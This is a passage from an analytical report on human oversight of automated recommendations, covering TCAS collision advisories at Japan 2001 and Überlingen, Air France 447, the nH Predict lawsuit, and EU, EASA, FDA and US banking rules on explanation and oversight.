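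Airlines are about to get similar tools. In October 2026, the aviation software company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced AI agents that help crews trade trips, build crew schedules and evaluate responses to disruptions (Ryan, 2026, *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*). The agents give reasons for their recommendations, and staff decide whether to act on them. The company was still seeking airlines for a development phase and expected a wider release in early 2027, so there is no operating record yet.

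Crew schedulers will be able to check part of this advice more reliably than bank analysts can check theirs. A separate program can add up each crew's duty and rest hours and reject an illegal proposal, however convincing the agent's explanation. But the company says the agents can also weigh fatigue, reserve coverage, cost and crew connections. A scheduler who sees a plan pass the legality check could easily assume that it also handles those factors well.

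## Accidents and disputes in which advice was followed or refused

Dispatchers and bank analysts may refuse a recommendation, but airline pilots must normally follow a collision-avoidance advisory. Two encounters between airliners, in 2001 and 2002, led to the current wording of that rule. In each, a controller told one crew to descend seconds before its collision-avoidance system issued an advisory to climb.

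The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the risk persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and displays the vertical speed the crew should fly. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the designers assumed that pilots would start the manoeuvre within five seconds. The first resolution advisory usually calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 ft per minute, which takes only a gentle push or pull on the controls.

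### Japan Airlines flights 907 and 958

On 31 January 2001, flight 907, a Boeing 747 carrying 427 people, was climbing away from Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 carrying 250, was cruising towards it at 37,000 ft. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that a trainee controller and the supervisor had both forgotten about the DC-10. When a conflict alert appeared on the radar display, the trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number.

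The 747's captain began to descend. Three seconds after the controller finished speaking, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the 747 and, at almost the same moment, a descend advisory to the DC-10. The DC-10's crew followed theirs, but the 747's captain kept descending. The supervisor then also tried to tell the DC-10 to descend, but addressed "JAL957", a flight that did not exist. In the last few seconds the 747's captain pushed the nose down hard and the DC-10's pilots pulled up. The 747's captain later estimated that the aircraft had missed each other by about 10 metres. The dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

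The captain refused the advisory because he could see the DC-10, assumed that the controller knew about all the traffic, and feared that the 747 would stall if he tried to climb with the engines throttled back. The commission tested the last concern in a simulator and found that the engines would have regained climb thrust in about ten seconds, and that the 747 could have reached about 37,800 ft by the time the two aircraft passed each other.

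The 747 could also have exchanged some of its speed for height, according to

Δh = (v₁² − v₂²)/2g,

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the climb and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The commission wrote that giving up 20 knots would gain more than 1,000 ft. Its worked example actually gives up 30 knots, for a gain of 1,390 ft. Giving up 20 would gain roughly 900 ft, which would still have been useful.

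Seeing the DC-10 helped the captain less than he thought. At 5 nautical miles, it spanned about 0.3 degrees of his view. It took about 16 seconds to grow to one degree and three more to reach two degrees, which left about four seconds before the aircraft met. He could not judge its height or tell that it was descending because there was no horizon or landmark behind it. The first officer, in a seat behind him, probably called out the descent, but the captain seems not to have taken this in.

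In the formal models, overriding advice makes more sense when the operator has information the program lacks. This captain believed he had such information, but his view of the DC-10 was much less informative than the altitude data TCAS was using.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 ft near Lake Constance, controlled by Zurich. One controller was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

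The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS issued a climb instruction to the Tupolev and a descend instruction to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, said, "It says: climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and gave the wrong position for the other aircraft. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, killing all 71 people on board.

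The sequence was almost the same as in Japan. The table gives times in seconds from the advisory that one crew refused.

| Event | Japan, 2001 | Überlingen, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller starts telling one crew to descend | −8 | −7 |
| TCAS tells that crew to climb | 0 | 0 |
| TCAS tells the other crew to descend faster | +14 | +14 |
| TCAS tells the first crew to climb faster | +31 | +28 |
| The aircraft meet | +36 | +36 |

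BFU could not tell which of three possible reasons explained the instructor's decision: he expected the controller to resolve the conflict, doubted that TCAS could overrule a controller, or didn't know that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice. But it thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The Japanese investigators thought the 747's captain found it psychologically difficult to reverse a manoeuvre he had begun. Both judgements fit the flight-planning experiments, in which an early recommendation affected how pilots treated later evidence.

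The Tupolev's manual was also unclear about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, while another described the controller's instructions and visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft but had never practised with it in a simulator.

### Why one crew's refusal defeats the advice

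Suppose two aircraft start at the same altitude, and each crew either stays level or changes altitude at 1,500 ft per minute. TCAS tells crew A to climb and crew B to descend. The table shows how quickly the vertical gap between the aircraft grows, in feet per minute.

| | B descends, as advised | B stays level | B climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climbs, as advised | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| A stays level | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
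| A descends | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

The aircraft at Überlingen collided because both descended, one crew following the controller and the other following TCAS. They collided about 1,100 ft below their starting altitude, so the Tupolev would have passed about that far beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller's late instruction would therefore probably have prevented the collision if neither aircraft had carried TCAS, and TCAS would have prevented it if the controller had said nothing.

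Here p, the chance that the advice is wrong, depends on what the other crew does, although the acceptance threshold treats it as fixed by the situation. The danger is that crews A and B both climb or both descend. Crew A should therefore follow its advisory whenever B is more likely to obey its own advisory than to do the opposite. A rule that all crews expect one another to follow makes B more likely to obey, which gives A a stronger reason to obey too.

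If one crew disobeys its advisory, however, it can be dangerous for the other to keep following theirs. The DC-10's pilots went against their advisory when they pulled up at the last moment, and the commission judged that they were right to. TCAS can reverse its advice, but the version on the Überlingen aircraft did so only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 ft apart vertically in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same rate and stayed at nearly the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. A later version, TCAS 7.1, has improved logic for this situation.

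### Putting the advisory above the controller

Under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures in force before these accidents, nothing in the procedures was to stop pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". BFU concluded that this gave pilots a freedom incompatible with TCAS. Japan Airlines told its pilots to follow TCAS advisories unless the captain considered doing so unsafe, but did not explain what would count as unsafe. Its simulator training had never included an advisory that contradicted a controller's instruction.

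The Japanese commission issued its final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. It asked ICAO to state that pilots should follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. That October, BFU similarly recommended that pilots follow the advisory unless doing so would be too dangerous, whether the conflicting instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO accepted the recommendations and amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. In May 2004 BFU was still asking ICAO to make its documents consistent.

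The FAA had already tried to influence pilots through accountability. In a 2001 circular quoted by BFU, it warned that a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". This resembles the one-sided penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but there is a good case for it here because pilots can judge so little by eye and the other crew is relying on them.

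Controllers also need to know when an advisory is in force. ICAO's procedures already barred them from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory, but a pilot making an emergency manoeuvre may have no chance to report it. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, and the Zurich controller did not hear them. The DC-10's crew reported theirs only after the two aircraft had passed. BFU therefore recommended developing a way to send advisories automatically to controllers' displays.

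### How often pilots comply

Case reports like these can show how an accident happened, because flight recorders, radar and radio recordings capture what advice each crew received and what it did, second by second. The reports can't show how often crews refuse advisories, because investigators seldom study encounters that end safely. If one crew in ten refused and every collision involved a refusal, someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that crews always refuse.

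Routine monitoring provides better evidence. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, examined radar data from the Boston area. Only 13% of pilots' responses to TCAS advisories were as prompt and strong as the system is designed for. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Kuchar and Drumm thought some of the pilots who went the opposite way had seen the other aircraft and decided the advisory was unnecessary.

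Most of those pilots may have been right that there was no danger, since TCAS also issues advisories when aircraft would have passed safely. But the Japanese analysis shows how unreliable such a judgement can be at high altitude, and a pilot can't see what advice the other crew has received. The Boston figures are also nearly twenty years old and cover one area, so they are a poor guide to the current worldwide rate.

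### ACAS X and the proposal to require it

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a large set of rules and thresholds, such as the 100 ft condition for a reversal. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify what outcomes to avoid and let a computer work out the best advice. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. It assigns a very high cost to a near-collision and lower costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A simplified form of the calculation is

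J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′),

where s is the current position and motion of the two aircraft, a is the advice and C is its immediate cost. The sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow, weighted by its probability P, and assumes the best advice a′ from then on. The computer solves this in advance and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates how likely each situation is, given imperfect tracking data, and picks the advice with the lowest average cost.

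The probabilities P can account for pilots who respond late or not at all, so ACAS X can apply Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's idea of choosing advice that suits how people actually follow it. Its advice still depends on the penalties its designers choose. If they penalize false alarms too heavily, the system will wait too long before warning the crew.

In 2026 a bill in the US House of Representatives proposed making the new system compulsory. The bill followed a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026), aircraft that must now carry TCAS would have to upgrade to ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. The FAA would set deadlines no later than the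 end of 2031, or 2033 if new standards required a further upgrade, and could extend them by up to two years. Civil helicopters in the busiest class of airspace would need a related version, ACAS Xr.

The bill would also have the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue advisories closer to the ground. The TCAS on the Überlingen aircraft gave no climb or descent advisories below about 1,000 ft, where a rule requiring pilots to follow them would have no effect. The Washington collision happened at about 300 ft.

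### Air France 447

Following automated guidance may also have harmed pilots. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

The guidance came from the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show pilots how to pitch and bank to follow a selected path. The BEA, the French investigation bureau, found in its final report (2012) that the bars disappeared and reappeared several times and sometimes indicated a nose-up input. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to switch the flight director off, but they left it on. The BEA concluded that the flight director's indications may have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate.

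This evidence is weaker than in the TCAS cases. The flight recorder did not store the position of the flight director bars, so investigators had to reconstruct it, and they could not establish that the pilot was following them. The BEA also gave other possible reasons why the crew failed to recognise the stall, including confusion with flying too fast. It recommended recording the bars' position and reviewing the flight director's logic so that the bars disappear or give suitable commands during a stall warning.

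Following the automated advice would have saved the Tupolev at Überlingen but could have made matters worse on flight 447. TCAS had good altitude data at Überlingen, while the A330 had lost reliable airspeed data. A rule that requires crews to follow automated advice needs to include a way to withdraw the advice when the data behind it fail.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In a dispute over US health insurance, an employer allegedly pressured its employees to follow a model called nH Predict. The model estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It is predictive, but it becomes prescriptive if an insurer stops paying on the predicted date.

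Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used the model to end payment against doctors' advice, and that employees risked discipline or dismissal for failing to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so staff would have had almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, they could have allowed some patients longer stays by giving others shorter ones. UnitedHealth says the model is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

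The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal their denials, and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials would be wrong, because patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, partly because the insurance documents had stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. At that stage a judge asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the model had replaced clinical judgement or whether managers had punished anyone for departing from it.

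The company's records could help test the allegation about pressure. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers had narrowed the target from 3% to 1%. If the target influenced staff, the lengths of stay that UnitedHealth paid for should have moved closer to the model's estimates after that change. The comparison would have to allow for any improvement in the model over the same period, which could have the same effect.

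## What the law requires of explanations and human oversight, and whether it works

The surviving nH Predict claims rest partly on the insurer's statement that clinicians would make the decisions. Legislators and regulators now expect many organisations that use automated recommendations to give people a similar role. Their rules differ in who must receive an explanation and how much power the operator must have, and some of the best-known rules don't apply yet.

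### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The articles on oversight give the operator no separate duties.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page says the instructions that providers give deployers must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. If this article covered the route planner in the storm example, the provider might have to warn airlines that the planner has no data on runway closures. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require an explanation of each recommendation.

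According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much. In the German diversion experiment, most pilots given recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover despite a warning about the program's limits.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%. The second person adds little if the same misleading photographs fool both.

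The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

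Many older systems will be exempt even after the high-risk rules take effect. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring program it bought in 2026 without the oversight that a new one would need.

A weaker duty on training has applied to all kinds of AI since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Under the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

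### Which recommendations count as high-risk

A system can fall under the high-risk rules even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a program that recommends whether a case handler should grant unemployment benefit. The Commission also treats a program that only flags applications for a fraud check as high-risk, because the flag can delay or stop a payment.

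These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Human review can still help exempt a system. The draft exempts a program that summarises medical reports for a case handler, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But people use summaries largely to avoid reading the originals. The Commission is assuming that case handlers will check the reports carefully, which is the kind of behaviour Article 14 is supposed to bring about.

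A similar problem affects the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. One program warns a control centre of impending power cuts, and staff decide what to do. The Commission treats it as outside the high-risk category, partly because a false warning would not itself cause a power cut. That reasoning does not address power cuts the program fails to predict. Staff who get used to the warnings may stop looking for trouble themselves, as students in Skitka's experiment did when their aid failed to announce an event. The Commission's stronger argument is that the program is one precaution among several and is not essential to running the grid safely.

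Most of the compliance work described earlier probably falls outside these rules too. *Annex III Classification*, a guide from the compliance vendor Glacis, quotes the text of Annex III, which covers programs that assess a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Software that monitors payments for money laundering doesn't assess creditworthiness, so an analyst who closes its alerts is unlikely to benefit from Article 14.

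### When a human signature counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects the person affected by a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the article by having an employee sign every decision unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the result.

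In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. On that view, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would owe none and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score.

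The court set no numerical threshold, and an agreement rate alone would be poor evidence of how strongly a lender draws on a score. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. The score changed the outcome for only three people if loan officers would have refused 95 of those 98 without seeing it, but for 48 if they would have refused only 50. A lender could estimate the score's effect by having officers decide a random sample of cases before they see it.

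In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result.

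This is a counterfactual explanation, and it can have the same weakness as counterfactual explanations for optimisers. An applicant told that €300 more income would have reached the threshold may assume that the lender would then approve the application, but the change might only produce a tie.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions in which a human played a real part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems may ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The research programme AlgoSoc points out that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one.

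Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment didn't postpone it. But the exemption for older systems covers every system on the market before December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably has little practical effect until then.

### Aviation rules still in draft

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to civil aviation indirectly. The European Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI that serves as a safety component. The requirements include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so aviation law will need its own provisions on the training and authority of the people who use AI.

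The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only to optimise performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program sold to save fuel could still qualify, because a mistyped storm minimum could make it recommend a dangerous route. Regulators would have to decide whether the dispatcher's power to refuse the route removes the danger.

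The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the detailed standards. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
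| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

Flyways would be at level 1. It would move to level 2 if an airline let it file its own routes unless a dispatcher objected in time, even if its calculations stayed the same.

Under the explainability objectives in EASA's March 2024 concept paper, explanations should be clear and relevant to the decision, their level of detail and timing should suit the situation, and users should be able to ask for more. The emphasis on timing fits evidence that experienced air traffic controllers preferred solutions without explanations while handling traffic. A developer could meet EASA's objectives by providing most of the explanation in training.

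EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation. EASA issued a draft third version of the concept paper in June 2026, and in September it still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

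In the same conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification (evidence that it is reliable enough for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An automatic check of crew hours could meet that test, but a dispatcher who looks at a recommended route and finds nothing wrong has not verified it independently. Pilots in the Layton experiment often started from the computer's route and compared the alternatives poorly. If regulators accepted a signature as verification, they could exempt a tool from the checks that would reveal its faults. EASA seems aware of this problem, since it warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

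The FAA's older Human Factors Design Standard covers systems the agency acquires for its own use, so it is more relevant to SMART than to an airline's planning software. The standard advises designers to let users decide when to consult a decision aid, and to have the aid alert them when a problem is beyond its capability. It recommends explanations that are short at first, with more detail on request. It also advises against decision aids where users lack the authority to decide or the time to act.

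### Clinicians who can review the reasons

In US medicine, software that explains its recommendations well enough can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, according to the Food and Drug Administration's page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria. The fourth, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that it must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

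The criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and the statute doesn't require evidence that they do it. Software could meet the criterion even if clinicians gave its explanations as little attention as the physicians in the eye-tracking study did.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers only one recommendation. It had interpreted the third criterion as excluding such software because the criterion refers to "recommendations", in the plural. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still reads the law this way but won't enforce that reading when only one option is "clinically appropriate". The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the software must still meet the other criteria.

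Covington and Arnold & Porter both point out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The developer will presumably have to judge in advance when only one treatment is suitable, and this may be the judgement a clinician ought to question. A patient with an unusual kidney condition may have a second option that the developer never considered. Showing a single recommendation also removes the comparison between alternatives that Layton and colleagues thought would make pilots look at the weather. But adding an unsuitable treatment just to make a list of two would waste the clinician's time and could mislead them.

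The FDA has also stopped treating support for time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, according to an article in the National Law Review. The fourth criterion still applies, and a clinician may not have time in an emergency to review the basis for a recommendation.

### Banks and the record of overrides

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. In the 2011 version, they told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. They treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding.

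The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has no equivalent passage in its sections on validation, monitoring and governance. It does recommend comparing a model's output with real outcomes and getting feedback from users. It also keeps "effective challenge", a critical review of a model by experts with enough independence and influence to change it. But these experts are evaluating the model and may never look at how analysts respond to its alerts.

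The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and replaces a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

SR 26-2's definition of a model leaves out much of the software that a compliance analyst uses. It excludes fixed rules, such as a threshold for cash deposits, if they are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a statistical risk score but not a language model that drafts the analyst's decision on the resulting alert. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on these newer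 systems. Until they issue something further, the guidance leaves each bank to choose its own controls.

### The assumptions behind oversight

Most of these rules are based on the assumptions that information about the recommendation reaches a competent person, and that this person has the time and authority to act on it, notices errors and answers for the result. The experiments and cases described earlier provide evidence on each of these assumptions.

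| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The information reaches the operator | Several pilots in the DLR study forgot that they could open the explanations |
| The operator is competent to use it | Training on when a tool was unreliable helped volunteers choose better routes under a heavy workload |
| The operator has time | Three contractors at Coinbase closed about 73,000 alerts, and over half of a sample failed a quality check |
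| The operator has authority | Staff allegedly risked dismissal for departing from nH Predict's estimates |
| The operator notices errors | Students followed about two-thirds of an aid's wrong instructions although reliable gauges contradicted them |
| Accountability makes the operator careful | It reduced students' errors but had no significant effect on pilots |

The nH Predict claim is an unproven allegation, and most of the experiments were small. Still, the training result suggests that some of these steps can be improved.

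But improving one step may achieve little if another is weak. Suppose each of the first five works in 90% of cases, independently of the others. The operator would then catch 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the program's errors. A display that always got the information across would raise this to 66%. If a backlog left operators enough time in only 20% of cases, they would catch 13% with the original display and still under 15% with the perfect one. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a tired operator with too many cases is also less likely to read an explanation or risk an argument with a manager.

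The AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how accurate decisions are after a person has reviewed an AI system's output. Article 13 requires the provider to state how accurate the system itself is, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it "effectively", without specifying how many errors they should catch. A provider and deployer could document every step in the table and still not know whether the oversight works.

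### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. A government may adopt an unreliable algorithm it would otherwise hesitate to use if an official has to approve each result. If a result is harmful, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

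Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person left in charge of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their task.

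A dispatcher could end up in the same position, because dispatchers share legal responsibility for the flight but may not have chosen the program's objective, its storm minimum or the number of flights to watch. Operators can also blame the tool, like the pilot who planned to show a judge a screenshot of the certified tool. If the company blames the operator and the operator blames the tool, nobody has much reason to fix the arrangement that caused the error.

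Some researchers defend human oversight, provided that institutions design it properly. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that effective overseers need the power to change what the system does (a stop button gives them only some of this), adequate knowledge of the system, self-control and intentions that fit their role. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), considers that overseers themselves may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards such as requiring them to justify their decisions, having them decide in groups and limiting their terms.

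Like Green, these writers all doubt that appointing a person is enough. They disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until an agency could show that its oversight works, whereas the AI Act will let organisations go ahead if they meet its requirements on design, staffing and documentation. Green's rule seems better suited to a new tool for cutting off benefits, where the existing procedure can continue during the tests. It is harder to apply to a collision warning, because people could die during the wait for better evidence about pilots.

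Oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person to listen to an objection that the form had no space for. An official who would be poor at spotting errors in thousands of routine cases can still do this by reviewing only the contested ones.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because users trust them more and notice fewer failures. If a program is wrong once in 10,000 cases, an analyst who reviews 20 cases a day will encounter an error about once every 500 working days.

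The outcome can still improve when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, and as a result its reviewers catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of cases with an uncaught error still falls, from 2% to 0.08%. The reviewers used to catch three errors in every 100 cases and now catch one in every 5,000. The process is safer, but the reviewers contribute much less to it, and it would be misleading for the employer to keep presenting them as the main safeguard.

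### Measuring whether oversight works

The most direct test is to insert known errors and count how many the operators catch. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A bank could do the same with past cases whose outcomes it knows. An airline could use a simulator or recorded flights, but it shouldn't put a dangerous route into live planning.

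Counting only the errors caught would reward operators who refuse everything. The organisation also needs to know how often they override good advice. A standard measure from signal detection theory combines the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator overrides, F is the share of right ones, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. An operator who overrides 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones scores 2.1. One who overrides 80% and 60% scores only 0.6, and someone who overrides at random scores zero. The score leaves out the cost of each kind of mistake, so an airline that loses far more from a diversion than from a detour should also calculate the total loss.

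Such tests need a fair number of cases. If operators catch 40 of 50 inserted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 67% to 89%. An analyst who received five inserted errors a month would take ten months to reach 50, so the results will usually be more informative about a team than about one person.

Inserted errors can also make operators more alert. If one real recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a bank adds errors to one in 100, analysts encounter errors about 11 times as often. The extra alertness is useful while the bank is testing, but the measured rate may not hold once the testing stops.

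A second method is to have experts review a sample of real decisions. The reviewers should see what the operator could have known at the time, but not how the case turned out or which option the program recommended. Otherwise they may judge the decision by its result or defer to the program. As with interviews, the sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. The organisation should write down the criteria before the review starts, since differing criteria seem to explain much of the disagreement between studies of drug-interaction alerts.

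Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect, because most software already records it. An analyst who closes 240 alerts in an eight-hour day spends an average of two minutes on each. If opening and reading the documents takes at least three minutes, the analyst can't have read them all. A longer time doesn't prove that the analyst was paying attention, and a target time per case would teach people to leave files open without reading them.

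All three methods depend on records that many organisations may not have. A practitioner who helps companies prepare for the AI Act writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that the same gaps keep appearing in the evidence companies need to show how each system is used, monitored, logged and escalated. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could also be too short, since the order against Coinbase came years after the company learned of some of its problems. Banks in the EU must instead keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

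The people who run these tests need some independence from the managers who bought the tool and set the workload. They also need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a bad result. If dispatchers caught only 10 of 50 inserted errors, the airline could change the display, give each dispatcher fewer flights or withdraw the program until it was more reliable. A reminder about automation bias would be cheaper, but the airline would have to repeat the test to find out whether the reminder had helped.
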